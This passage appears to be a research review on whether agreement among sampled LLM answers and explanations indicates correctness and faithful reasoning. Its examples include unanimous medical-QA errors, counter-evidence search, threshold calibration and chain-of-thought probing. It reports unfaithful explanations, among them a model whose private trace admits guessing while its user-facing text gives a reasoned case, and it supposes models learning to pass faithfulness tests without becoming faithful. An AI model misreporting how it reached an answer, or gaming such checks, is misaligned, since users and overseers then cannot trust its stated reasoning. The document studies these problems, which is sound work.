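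Other evidence is more favorable to comparing models. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on only 6 of 198 GPQA questions and on none of 530 math problems. Some of the six are disputes about what answer was expected. In one, all four models gave an energy of 1,900 kJ per mole, while the answer key gave the same quantity per gram. In another, they identified the right molecule but left out details of its three-dimensional structure. A rotation problem looks more like a real shared error, since all four made the same assumption and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

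### From answers to explanations

Almost all of this evidence concerns agreement between answers. Applying it to explanations assumes that samples which repeat a wrong answer also repeat the reasons for it. If the reasons differed from sample to sample, comparing explanations would expose errors that comparing answers misses.

*Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the assumption in mathematics. A language model judged whether pairs of wrong solutions contained the same basic error. On 94 percent of the problems, solutions with the same wrong answer were more likely to share an error than solutions with different wrong answers. They also had more wording in common.

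In one example, a model had to add up the radii of all circles with a given center that are tangent to a parabola. All 32 samples set up the same function and found the two values that correspond to radii of 9 and 41, whose sum is 50. Nine samples kept only the radius of 9, and four kept only the radius of 41. Six found one radius, allowed it to be negative as well, and added the two to get 0. A score based on matching these explanations sentence by sentence would show much overlap even between right and wrong ones, because they differ only in how they interpret the same two values. It would probably show more overlap among explanations that reach the same wrong answer.

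Correct explanations might repeat more often than wrong ones. For questions on which the answers already agree, the odds formula can include this as a second multiplier, the rate of explanation agreement among correct answers divided by the rate among wrong ones. In the earlier example with 40 percent accuracy, high answer agreement raised the odds of being right to 1.2, a 55 percent chance. If the explanations also agree for 80 percent of those correct answers and 60 percent of the wrong ones, the odds rise to 1.2 × 0.8/0.6 = 1.6, a 62 percent chance. If the two percentages are equal, comparing explanations doesn't change the odds. If they are reversed because correct solutions take several routes while wrong ones share a misconception, agreement between explanations lowers the chance to 47 percent.

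None of these studies of repeated answers measures the second multiplier. The gain from RACE's explanation signal suggests that this multiplier can differ from 1 on factual questions, although the shortened traces included the answers. Unanimous errors on medical questions are a more direct test. The second multiplier may also vary with the type of question, as the first does, so a value measured on arithmetic might not hold for medicine.

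Misleading details in a question can cause reasoning errors without making a model less consistent. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on problems from a graduate economics exam, with and without an irrelevant detail meant to mislead them. With the detail added, the share of responses whose reasoning matched the reference solution fell from 58 to 46 percent. The responses remained just as coherent, and the final answers were just as consistent across five rounds.

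Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that a shared misconception can produce high agreement between explanations, so their composite score includes a separate check of whether each step is valid. The score is the geometric mean of four signals, so a single low value reduces it sharply. If answer agreement, explanation agreement and support for the answer all score 0.9 but step validity scores 0.1, an ordinary average with equal weights gives 0.70, while the geometric mean gives 0.52. As step validity approaches zero, so does the composite score, however well the explanations agree. A model from a different family must perform the check, or a symbolic program where possible.

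## Unanimous medical answers checked through their explanations

When every sample gives the same answer, counting answers can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, tested whether the explanations can. Their system, ProbeGuard, either answers a multiple-choice medical question or refers it to a clinician. Comparing the explanations helped a little, and searching for evidence against the agreed answer helped somewhat more.

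### How often unanimous answers are wrong

ProbeGuard builds on an existing question-answering system, which samples eight answers with explanations. If the answers differ, the system retrieves medical documents about the disputed points and has the model answer again, for up to eight rounds. In the later rounds, it prompts the model for answers with "lower entropy", which is in effect a request for agreement. Agreement reached this way is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 13.4 percent of answers were wrong when all eight samples agreed immediately, compared with 58.2 percent when agreement took until the fourth round.

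The explanation check applies to questions on which all eight samples agree in the first round. Qwen3-8B, the main model in the study, gave unanimous answers to 746 MedQA questions, and 100 of those answers were wrong.

| Question set | Questions with unanimous answers | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
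| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

The last set contains expert-level questions, on which Qwen3-8B did little better than guessing. They were hard for much larger models too. *MedXpertQA* (2025), which introduced the set, reports that OpenAI's o1 got 96 percent of the MedQA questions right but only 45 percent of the text questions in the new set.

Some of these errors may come from flawed questions. For *Medmarks* (2026), a physician reviewed samples from several medical question sets and found MedQA questions that depend on a missing photograph or summary. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that twelve models all got wrong. One has a garbled correct option, and another refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't contain. If some of the 100 unanimous errors on MedQA come from flaws like these, the true error rate is lower than 13.4 percent, and the tests below probably understate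 how well each signal finds real errors.

### Comparing the concluding claims

Wang and colleagues expect explanations of a correct answer to cite the same medical mechanism. They argue that when the samples agree on a wrong answer, there is no such mechanism to cite, so each sample has to make up its own justification and the explanations diverge.

To measure this, they compare only the concluding claim of each explanation. A fixed rule extracts it:

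1. Remove the tag that marks the answer and split the remaining text into sentences.
2. Among the last five sentences, keep up to three that contain a cue such as "answer", "correct", "therefore" or "most likely".
3. If none of the five contains a cue, keep the final sentence.

The paper gives two reasons for not comparing whole explanations. First, the explanations are too long for the entailment classifier, so what gets compared would depend on where the software cuts them off. Second, they share most of their vocabulary because they all discuss the same options and anatomy. According to the paper, this overlap raises the entailment scores and hides disagreements in the logic.

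A language model could extract the claims instead, but this would take more computation, and a model that summarizes its own reasoning might hide the inconsistencies that the score is meant to detect. RACE's extractor made a similar change when it restated a "likely" claim as a plain statement.

The score for a question with N explanations is

RSE = mean over all pairs i < j of min(e_ij, e_ji)

where e_ij is the probability that claim i entails claim j. Eight explanations give 28 pairs. Taking the lower of the two probabilities means that a pair scores well only if each claim supports the other.

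Suppose three samples agree that *Staphylococcus aureus* caused a patient's pneumonia, and their concluding claims are:

- **Claim 1:** The answer is *S. aureus*, because the patient caught the infection in hospital.
- **Claim 2:** The answer is *S. aureus*.
- **Claim 3:** The answer is *S. aureus*, because the patient is coughing up pus.

With invented but plausible probabilities, the calculation is:

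| Pair | First entails second | Second entails first | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.08 |

The score is the average of the last column, 0.10. Averaging the two directions would give 0.40. If all three samples had ended with "The answer is *S. aureus*", the score would be close to 1, whatever reasons they gave before it.

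That last case is a weakness of the method, because a concluding claim often contains the answer without the reason. In the paper's example of the extraction rule, the extracted claim is only that option C best describes the function of an antibody. Eight claims like that would entail each other even if the reasons before them conflicted. The score can also be low only because some samples put their reason in the last sentence and others put it earlier.

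The paper calls the score "rationale semantic entropy", even though the score rises with agreement, while entropy falls. The name comes from an earlier version that sorted the claims into clusters and computed the entropy of the clusters, as semantic entropy does for answers. With eight claims, that entropy can't exceed ln 8, or 2.08, and reaches it whenever no two claims are equivalent. Many of the most suspicious questions therefore tied at the maximum. Averaging the probabilities avoids the ties but raised the AUROC only from 0.578 to 0.587 on MedQA and from 0.593 to 0.613 on the medical questions in MMLU-Pro.

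### What the explanations add

Disagreement between answers contributes to the CoTA and RACE scores, but it can't contribute to this one because the answers are identical. Unlike the similar measure that Shukla and colleagues proposed, this one has results, which give a fairly direct estimate of the second multiplier, the extra evidence from agreement between explanations once the answers agree.

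The table gives AUROCs for separating right from wrong unanimous answers with Qwen3-8B. The keep rate comes from the search for counter-evidence described below.

| Signal | MedQA | MMLU-Pro, medicine | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation score alone | 0.587 | 0.613 | Not reported |
| Keep rate alone | 0.642 | 0.638 | 0.729 |
| Both combined | 0.685 | 0.688 | Not reported |

The paper does not report the explanation score separately for its other two models, Llama-3.1-8B and the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B. With only 100 wrong answers, the standard error on MedQA is about 0.03, so the score is probably better than guessing, but not by much.

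If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 0.587, a threshold that keeps half of the right answers also keeps about 38 percent of the wrong ones. The second multiplier is then 0.50/0.38, or about 1.3. On MedQA, this threshold would lower the error rate among accepted answers from 13.4 to 10.5 percent, but a clinician would have to handle about half of the unanimous questions.

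Simpler signals did as well or better on the unanimous answers. Asking the model how confident it was gave an AUROC of 0.599, P(True) gave 0.602, and the average log-probability of the model's text gave 0.680. Adding the log-probability to the explanation score and the keep rate raised the combined AUROC to 0.730, so the signals don't fully duplicate each other. But log-probability is unreliable in general, because its AUROC across all MedQA questions, unanimous or not, was 0.400, which is worse than guessing.

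The paper's most prominent result, an AUROC of 0.696 compared with 0.512 for agreement, also covers all MedQA questions. The 0.696 comes from a logistic regression model that combines 34 measurements. The comparison overstates the model's advantage because the 0.512 is for agreement in the final round, which is nearly always complete since the system stops once the samples agree. Agreement in the first round scored 0.677, and the entropy of the first-round answers scored 0.681. When Wang and colleagues replaced logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, another standard method, the combined score fell to 0.644, below both first-round scores.

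The explanations contributed to the combined score. Removing the measurements based on them lowered the AUROC on MedQA from 0.696 to 0.682, while removing any one of the other four groups didn't lower it.

### Do repeated mistakes have different reasons?

The paper contains a counterexample to its own assumption. A patient who has spent a week in hospital after a stroke develops pneumonia, and all eight samples name *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital. The samples share this mistake and the reason for it, since every explanation relies on that common pattern and none mentions that the patient caught the infection in hospital.

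The four models in *LLMs as a Jury* made similar unanimous errors. The paper traces each one to a convention or assumption that all the models shared, except for two correct answers that the grading program misread.

Correct answers can also have different reasons. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, measured how similar the explanations were when three copies of a model chose the same answer to a medical question. In the 50 correctly answered MedQA questions with the least similar explanations after debate, the copies followed different but compatible lines of reasoning in 23 and cited conflicting facts in only two. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), language models explained why they rejected the wrong options on a Spanish medical exam. A judge model rated 64 to 74 percent of the reasons valid, but only 14 to 18 percent matched the reason a physician had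 given. A lack of overlap between explanations is therefore weak evidence of a mistake.

Explanations of wrong answers tended to agree less, with AUROCs of 0.587 and 0.613. This may be because easier questions lead to both more uniform explanations and more correct answers, rather than because the model made up separate justifications across samples. The paper reports that the explanation score is only loosely related to a question's difficulty, but it measures difficulty by the number of rounds and the amount of retrieval. Both are the same for every question with a unanimous first round, so they can't rule out an effect of difficulty within that group.

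Agreement also depends on how a prompt asks for the explanations. Wang and Yang had the copies back every claim with a named medical fact and say whether they agreed with each other's claims. On MedQA, the average similarity of their reasoning after the debate was 0.912, compared with 0.787 after an ordinary debate. Accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A developer could therefore raise an agreement score considerably without making the answers more reliable.

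### Searching for evidence against the answer

ProbeGuard's second check doesn't compare explanations. It has three steps:

1. The model writes two to four search queries for evidence that could contradict the unanimous answer.
2. The system retrieves up to eight documents with its usual search tools.
3. The model answers the question eight more times with these documents in the prompt. The prompt names the earlier answer and asks the model to reconsider it, but not to change it unless the evidence warrants a change.

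The keep rate is the share of the eight new answers that match the original. The paper counts the original answer as flipped if it no longer has a majority among them. Across MedQA, MMLU-Pro medicine and MedMCQA, 14.0 to 26.5 percent of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers flipped, compared with 3.3 to 5.5 percent of its right ones.

In the pneumonia case, one query was about common causes of hospital-acquired pneumonia in stroke patients. All eight new answers switched to *Staphylococcus aureus*, the answer in the key. The earlier explanations had agreed with each other, so comparing them might well have missed the error.

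Three control experiments on MedQA tested whether the documents caused the flips or the model was just giving in to a challenge:

| What the model received | Wrong answers that flipped | Right answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge and counter-evidence | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Challenge only | 0% | 0% |
| Challenge and unrelated documents | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Counter-evidence with a neutral instruction | 12.0% | 3.6% |

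These results are good evidence that the content of the documents matters. The most likely reason is that the test in effect checks the answer against an outside source, since searching for evidence against a wrong answer can turn up support for the right one, while searching for evidence against a right answer finds less.

Still, the check misses most errors. On MedQA, 14 of the 100 wrong answers flipped, as did about 27 of the 646 right ones, so about a third of the flipped answers were wrong. Referring all the flipped answers to a clinician would leave an error rate of 12.2 percent among the rest, only slightly below the overall rate of 13.4 percent. The keep rate is a finer measure than flips because it also counts partial changes.

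Models also differ in how easily they abandon their answers, so a keep rate of 0.5 means something different for each model. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned up to 28.3 percent of its right answers, although it abandoned wrong ones more often, at 54.2 percent.

Retrieved documents can also mislead. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models the same retrieved report on each of 169 radiology questions. The models then agreed more on 95 questions where the majority answer was correct and on 11 where it was wrong. These reports were meant to be neutral, whereas ProbeGuard searches specifically for opposing evidence, so its rates may differ.

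The search also added 114 seconds to the 72 seconds the system needed to answer a typical MedQA question.

### Setting a threshold with a bounded error rate

To decide which unanimous answers to accept, ProbeGuard adds the keep rate and the explanation score, after converting each to the number of standard deviations above or below its average. It then sets an acceptance threshold with a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, developed for machine learning models in general. The user chooses a maximum error rate, α, and the method looks for a threshold that the data show to be safe. For the unanimous MedQA questions, it works as follows:

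1. Set aside half of the questions, with their correct answers, for calibration.
2. Consider 20 possible thresholds, which accept the highest-scoring 5 percent of answers, the highest-scoring 10 percent, and so on up to 100 percent.
3. For each threshold, count the accepted answers, n, and the errors among them, E.
4. Calculate how likely it would be to see E or fewer errors if the true error rate were α. This is the p-value, P[Bin(n, α) ≤ E], where Bin(n, α) is the number of errors in n independent answers that each have a probability α of being wrong.
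5. Reject any threshold whose p-value is above 0.05/40, or 0.00125.
6. Choose the remaining threshold that accepts the most answers. If none remains, refer every question to a clinician.

The fifth step divides by 40 to correct for the number of tests, one for each of 20 thresholds for unanimous questions and 20 for questions on which the samples agreed only in a later round. With this correction, the chance of choosing any threshold whose true error rate exceeds α is at most 5 percent.

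Suppose α is 15 percent and a threshold accepts 200 calibration answers. An error rate of 15 percent would produce 30 errors on average. The threshold passes with 15 errors, which give a p-value of 0.0010, but fails with 16, which give 0.0021. The observed error rate therefore has to be 7.5 percent or lower to establish that the true rate is no more than 15 percent.

At this setting, ProbeGuard accepted 55.3 percent of the unanimous MedQA answers, and 9.0 percent of the accepted answers were wrong. Both figures are averages over 50 random divisions of the same questions into calibration and test halves. The error rate in the test half never exceeded 15 percent. The accepted answers cover about 32 percent of all MedQA questions.

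The guarantee holds even if the score is useless, because a poor score only makes it harder to find a threshold that passes. Meeting the guarantee is therefore not evidence that the explanations are informative. Only 13.4 percent of the unanimous answers were wrong, so accepting all of them would have kept the error rate below 15 percent, but the calibration set was too small to establish this. When Wang and colleagues enlarged it to 875 unanimous questions, the accepted share rose to 89.2 percent with the same score. For HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which was wrong on 6.2 percent of its unanimous answers, ProbeGuard accepted 99.7 percent of them without any extra data.

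A 10 percent error limit is harder to meet because it is below Qwen3-8B's initial error rate. With the larger calibration set, ProbeGuard accepted 21.9 percent of the unanimous answers at this limit, and 6.5 percent of those were wrong. The paper reports these results only for the combined score, so it is unclear how many answers the explanation score could certify alone.

### When the questions change

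The calculation assumes that the calibration questions and the new questions are independent draws from the same population. If the new questions are harder, the guarantee no longer applies. For example, with a threshold that accepts 60 percent of right answers and 35 percent of wrong ones, about 8 percent of accepted answers would be wrong on MedQA, but about 69 percent would be wrong on MedXpertQA.

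A smaller change in the mix of questions can have the same effect, because the guarantee applies to the average over all unanimous questions, not to each type. In the paper's breakdown of MedQA results by medical specialty, 4.0 percent of the accepted answers in endocrinology were wrong, compared with 19.1 percent in emergency medicine. The emergency figure is above the 15 percent limit, but it is uncertain because the data included only 42 unanimous emergency questions. A hospital that used the system mainly in its emergency department could exceed the limit even if its questions were no harder than those in MedQA. Switching to another model or document collection would also require recalibrating the system, since either could change the scores and the errors.

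Wang and colleagues also pooled the unanimous questions from MedQA and MMLU-Pro medicine for calibration, but no threshold passed at any error limit they tried, from 5 to 20 percent. A hospital would instead need correct answers for a sample of its own questions, and would have to collect a new sample as its cases changed. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) also uses Learn-then-Test with local labels, for questions about medical images. In that study, confidence estimators trained on ordinary photographs transferred poorly to medical images.

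## Whether a repeated explanation describes how the answer was produced

A model can give the same reasons in every sample and still have reached its answer in some other way. Suppose it has seen so many sums like the peach problem that it has the answer 28 before it writes anything. It then writes 17 + 11 = 28 every time because that is the usual way to present such an answer, so its explanations agree perfectly even though it would have answered 28 without them.

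Suppose a model can't find the answer without writing out its reasoning, and uses addition on some runs and algebra on others. Each explanation produced the answer that follows it, even though the explanations have little in common. So neither high nor low agreement establishes whether the explanations are faithful.

### Reading the answer before the explanation

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for answers that a model settles on early. They used five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and four sets of two-choice questions about anachronisms, logic, social behavior and sports. Their method has three steps:

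1. Record the model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt, just before it starts its explanation.
2. On 500 training questions, average the activations separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between the two averages is a direction, w.
3. On 500 new questions, predict the final answer from how closely the activations point along w.

The AUROC for predicting the answer in advance was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. It was at least 0.988 for anachronisms and social behavior, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logic. Explanations also helped most on the logic questions, where they raised one model's accuracy from 65 to 90 percent, so the answer was harder to predict where explanations helped more.

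The activations at the end of the prompt are the same for every resample of a question, because sampling hasn't started yet, so a prediction made from them is also the same. That prediction would often be wrong if the model's answer varied between resamples, so an AUROC of 0.99 implies that the model gives the same answer in nearly all resamples of most questions. Cox and colleagues didn't compare explanations across resamples, so their results don't show whether the explanations repeat too.

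### Steering the answer

To test whether the direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations at every token the model wrote. They pushed correct "yes" answers toward "no" and correct "no" answers toward "yes". For comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w.

Pushing along w changed more answers than the random pushes did for every model and question set, and the gap was widest for the two largest models. The paper plots these rates against the strength of the push without giving a single figure. The random pushes eventually changed about half of the answers, as guessing would on a two-choice question, so only the excess over the random pushes is evidence that w represents the answer.

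A language model, GPT-5-mini, then classified the explanations that led to the changed answers, which were all wrong. The table shows its labels for 200 of these explanations, which Cox and colleagues drew at random to check the model's consistency.

| Pattern | Premises | Does the answer follow? | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | At least one false | Yes | 47 |
| Non-entailment | All true | No | 40 |
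| Hallucination | At least one false | No | 108 |
| Sound reasoning (a labeling error) | All true | Yes | 5 |

In one confabulation, the model supported its new answer by calling the footballer Lionel Messi a basketball player. In a case of non-entailment, it correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit but then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation shows intact reasoning, since the model has to choose a falsehood that fits the answer. But more than half of these explanations were hallucinations, which are equally consistent with general confusion. Hallucinations became more common as the push grew stronger, so the results from gentle pushes are more informative. The judge's labels are only fairly reliable, since its second reading matched its first 81.5 percent of the time.

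The pushes also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so some of the changes may come from forcing that answer directly rather than from altering a decision made before the explanation. Stopping the pushes just before the answer would separate these two effects, but Cox and colleagues leave that to later work.

### Models trained to reason

The same method worked poorly on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. Its answers were harder to predict in advance on every question set except anachronisms, and steering changed barely more of them than random pushes did.

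Models may decide on an action before they start reasoning about it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a software tool. Before the reasoning began, they could predict the decision with an AUROC above 0.9 on both benchmarks. At the strongest settings, steering reversed 11 to 79 percent of decisions, while steering with a direction taken from an unrelated task reversed none.

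In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool available set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. After steering, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100. But the prompt often makes it obvious whether a suitable tool exists, so an early decision in such cases doesn't imply that the model also settles on an answer early when the problem is hard.

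Other results suggest that the timing depends on the task. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that models often had their final answer from the start on questions that mainly require recall, but needed their written reasoning on harder ones. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared decisions about whether to intervene made with and without reasoning. A probe could read the decision immediately when there was no reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.997, but only near the end when the model reasoned first.

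Reasoning models may also write a private trace followed by a separate explanation for the user. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a small Qwen model writes in its trace that it guessed, then presents a reasoned case for option C. Comparing only the explanations shown to users would miss the mention of guessing, no matter how many were sampled.

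### Do faithfulness tests measure faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that many tests of faithfulness instead measure whether a model's outputs still fit together after researchers edit a question or an explanation. They call this property self-consistency, a term that other papers use for majority voting. They consider the property necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because one part of a network could produce the answer while another produces a matching explanation.

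Researchers ran eight existing tests and a new measure on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. For a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the share of explanations that passed on one task ranged from 1 to 65 percent, depending on the test. On the same task, GPT-2, a much older model, gave the same answers when its explanation was shortened and when a suggested answer was added to the prompt. It scored 0 percent on the first test, called early answering, because that test counts an unchanged answer as unfaithful, and 100 percent on the second, which counts an unchanged answer as faithful.

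These tests disagree, so they aren't interchangeable. Some or all of them may still work, since each might detect a different way for an explanation to mislead.

The CC-SHAP measure compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. To estimate a contribution, a program hides different parts of the input and records how the probability of the output changes. The score is the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions.

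Suppose the peach question comes with a suggestion that the answer is 6. The numbers 17 and 11 each contribute 0.1 to the answer, and the suggestion contributes 0.8. For the explanation, the numbers contribute 0.45 each and the suggestion 0.1. The similarity is 0.32 because the answer depended mostly on the suggestion, while the explanation depended mostly on the numbers. Parcalabescu and Frank still classify this similarity as a measure of self-consistency, though one closer to the model's inner workings.

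The paper that introduced CC-SHAP repeated its tests three times on one task. The results of the older tests varied widely because the models wrote different explanations each time. CC-SHAP scores barely changed, which the paper attributes to the inputs' contributions staying nearly constant. A model can therefore vary its explanation while using the question in much the same way, which is another reason not to treat low agreement between explanations as a sign of unfaithfulness.

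Their necessary condition requires an answer to fit the explanation given with it. It doesn't require explanations to match across resamples, so the model that alternates between addition and algebra can meet the condition every time.

### Replies to the objection

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) defends consistency checks as a way to measure faithfulness. If a model names certain words as essential to its prediction, it shouldn't be able to make the same prediction without them. This is compatible with Parcalabescu and Frank's view that consistency is necessary, since failing a check can show that an explanation is false, even if passing proves little. *Position* (2026) also treats faithfulness tests as forms of self-consistency and proposes using them to train models. Such training could improve explanations, but a model might learn to pass the tests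 without becoming more faithful.

Deleting a step from an explanation leaves the same knowledge in the model's parameters, so the model may restore the step. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the model to make one step less likely, then asked the question again without an explanation. They counted the explanation as faithful if doing this for at least one step changed the answer.

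Across four models and four sets of questions, 22 to 71 percent of explanations passed. The older method, which inserts a mistake into the text, identified fewer faithful explanations in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. The measure covers only questions that the model answers the same way with and without an explanation.

Side effects could account for some of the passes. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on StrategyQA, unlearning a step changed 4.3 percent of the answers to other questions. An explanation has about five steps, so if these changes were independent, side effects alone would cause about 20 percent of explanations to pass, compared with the observed 31 percent. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, the same calculation gives 8 percent, well below the observed 40 percent, so the method seems to detect real reliance there.

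Tutek and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound. A faithful explanation may fail their test because a model that knows several valid routes to the answer can lose one and still reach it. Reading the steps cannot replace the test, because people's ratings of how well a step supported the answer correlated at only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning it.

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much internal consistency reveals about causes. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after an explanation. They then removed the shared features and measured how much the answer's probability fell.

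Removing shared features had a large effect, while removing the same number of other features had almost none. But the degree of overlap only weakly predicted the size of the effect. When overlap was above the median, the effect was above its own median 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by definition across all cases. Some of the features that mattered also never appeared in the written explanation. Given how weakly overlap inside the model predicted the effect, overlap between its written explanations is unlikely to be a strong predictor.

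### Whether more samples help

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* tested whether drawing more explanations makes them more faithful. The study drew 1, 5 or 20 explanations for each of 100 GSM8K problems at a temperature of 0.7. It measured faithfulness with the simplified form of early answering, which scores an explanation 1 if its answer differs from the one the model gives without an explanation, and 0 if it doesn't.

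| Model | Faithfulness with 1, 5 and 20 samples | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.54, 0.51, 0.50 | 78%, 90%, 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.27, 0.89, 0.66 | 78%, 74%, 74% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.44, 0.48, 0.54 | 98%, 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.26, 0.21, 0.22 | 81%, 86%, 83% |

The paper concludes that the effect depends on the model. It suggests that Claude "overthinks" when it has to produce several explanations, and so changes answers that were right at first.

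That interpretation is hard to accept. Each explanation comes from a separate request with the same prompt, so the model receives no information about how many others the researchers will draw. The program scores each explanation separately and averages the results, so drawing more explanations should make the average more precise without moving it up or down. With 100 problems, the standard error of Claude's first score is about 0.04, so chance can't explain a rise of 0.62. A change in the model service or a failure to extract answers is a more likely cause. The other three models' scores moved by at most 0.10.

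Any change of answer also raises the score, even from right to wrong. The study therefore gives little reason to think that sampling more explanations makes each one more faithful.

### Changing one step and predicting the result

Better evidence comes from changing a step and predicting the new answer. In explanation A of the peach problem, one could change "11 fewer" to "12 fewer", delete the later steps and let the model continue. If the model uses that step, it should answer 29. If it still answers 28, the edit had no effect on the answer, perhaps because the model used the number in the question instead. Any other answer suggests that the edit only disrupted the model's output.

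*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a version of this test. The researchers edit an explanation as little as possible so that it supports a different answer, then give the edited version to the model in a new session. They count the original explanation as faithful only if the model switches to that answer.

A model can pass an edit test without needing its explanation. On the anachronism questions, Cox and colleagues found that replacing the explanation with dots changed only 2 to 14 percent of answers, while replacing it with a subtly wrong explanation changed 52 to 78 percent. The models could answer without an explanation but often followed a false one. An edit test alone would count many of these explanations as faithful, so it needs a second test that removes the explanation.

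Researchers could check whether agreement scores indicate faithfulness by running both tests on many individual explanations from the same set of questions. If the scores do, the model should respond as predicted more often for explanations with high scores than for those with low scores, even among questions of similar difficulty.

### A composite score

Shukla and colleagues propose combining such edits with agreement. Their score, designed for math problems, has four parts, each between 0 and 1:

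| Part | How the program computes it |
|---|---|
| Step validity, P | A mix of the geometric mean and the minimum of the probabilities that each step is valid |
| Answer support, S | A weighted average of the probability that the explanation entails the answer and the response to edits |
| Answer agreement, C | One minus the entropy of the sampled answers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 |
| Explanation stability, D | One minus the average claim-alignment distance between explanations of the most common answer |

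The composite is a weighted geometric mean:

score = 100 × P^(w_P) × S^(w_S) × C^(w_C) × D^(w_D)

The weights sum to one. As noted earlier, a part close to zero pulls the whole score down, however stable the explanations are.

Each edit must change a single claim, leave every other step unchanged and alter at most 20 percent of the step's tokens. It can't reveal the expected answer, and either a symbolic program or two independent judges must approve it. The program records the predicted change before requesting a new answer, so nobody can keep an edit because it happened to work. If fewer than two edits qualify, the program gives no score.

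Explanation A would probably get no score. Changing "11 fewer" to "12 fewer" alters one word in seven, which is allowed, but changing "Jake has 17" to "Jake has 18" alters one in three, which is too many. Changing the result in "17 + 11 = 28" would reveal the expected answer. Even the permitted edit is a poor test, because the last step still gives 28 as the result. Lanham and colleagues avoided this problem in their version by having the model rewrite everything after an inserted mistake.

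Shukla and colleagues expect many refusals. If each edit has a 55 percent chance of approval (an assumed figure, not a measured one), three attempts produce fewer than two approved edits 42.5 percent of the time, and five attempts do so 13.1 percent of the time.

The formula also penalizes a failed edit test less than it seems to. Suppose every resample gives the same valid explanation, with an entailment score of 0.98, but no edit changes the answer, so the response to edits is 0. With equal weight on each, answer support is 0.49. If step validity is 0.95 and both kinds of agreement are perfect, the composite is still 83.

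Another model might pass the edit test but split 16 resamples evenly between addition and algebra. If explanations match perfectly within each method and not at all between them, stability is 0.47. With step validity and answer support both at 0.95, the composite is 81, slightly below the score of the explanation that had no effect on the answer. Shukla and colleagues plan to fit the weights to labeled examples, which could change this order. Multiplying the entailment probability by the response to edits, instead of averaging them, would prevent the problem directly.

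In the standard design, a model from a different family reads the edited explanation and answers the question, to keep the checks independent. Its response shows whether the text leads a reader to the answer, but not whether the original model relied on that text. Testing that would require giving the edited explanation back to the original model. The paper plans to compare judges from the same and different families, and it states that the score evaluates written text, not a model's private computation.

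The paper proposes a framework and reports no pilot or confirmatory results. In its preregistered study, people will label 2,400 solutions according to whether the reasoning is valid and whether the answer is correct. With those labels, the study can test whether the score detects correct answers with invalid reasoning, but not whether it identifies faithful explanations, because a model can write a valid derivation for an answer it had already chosen.
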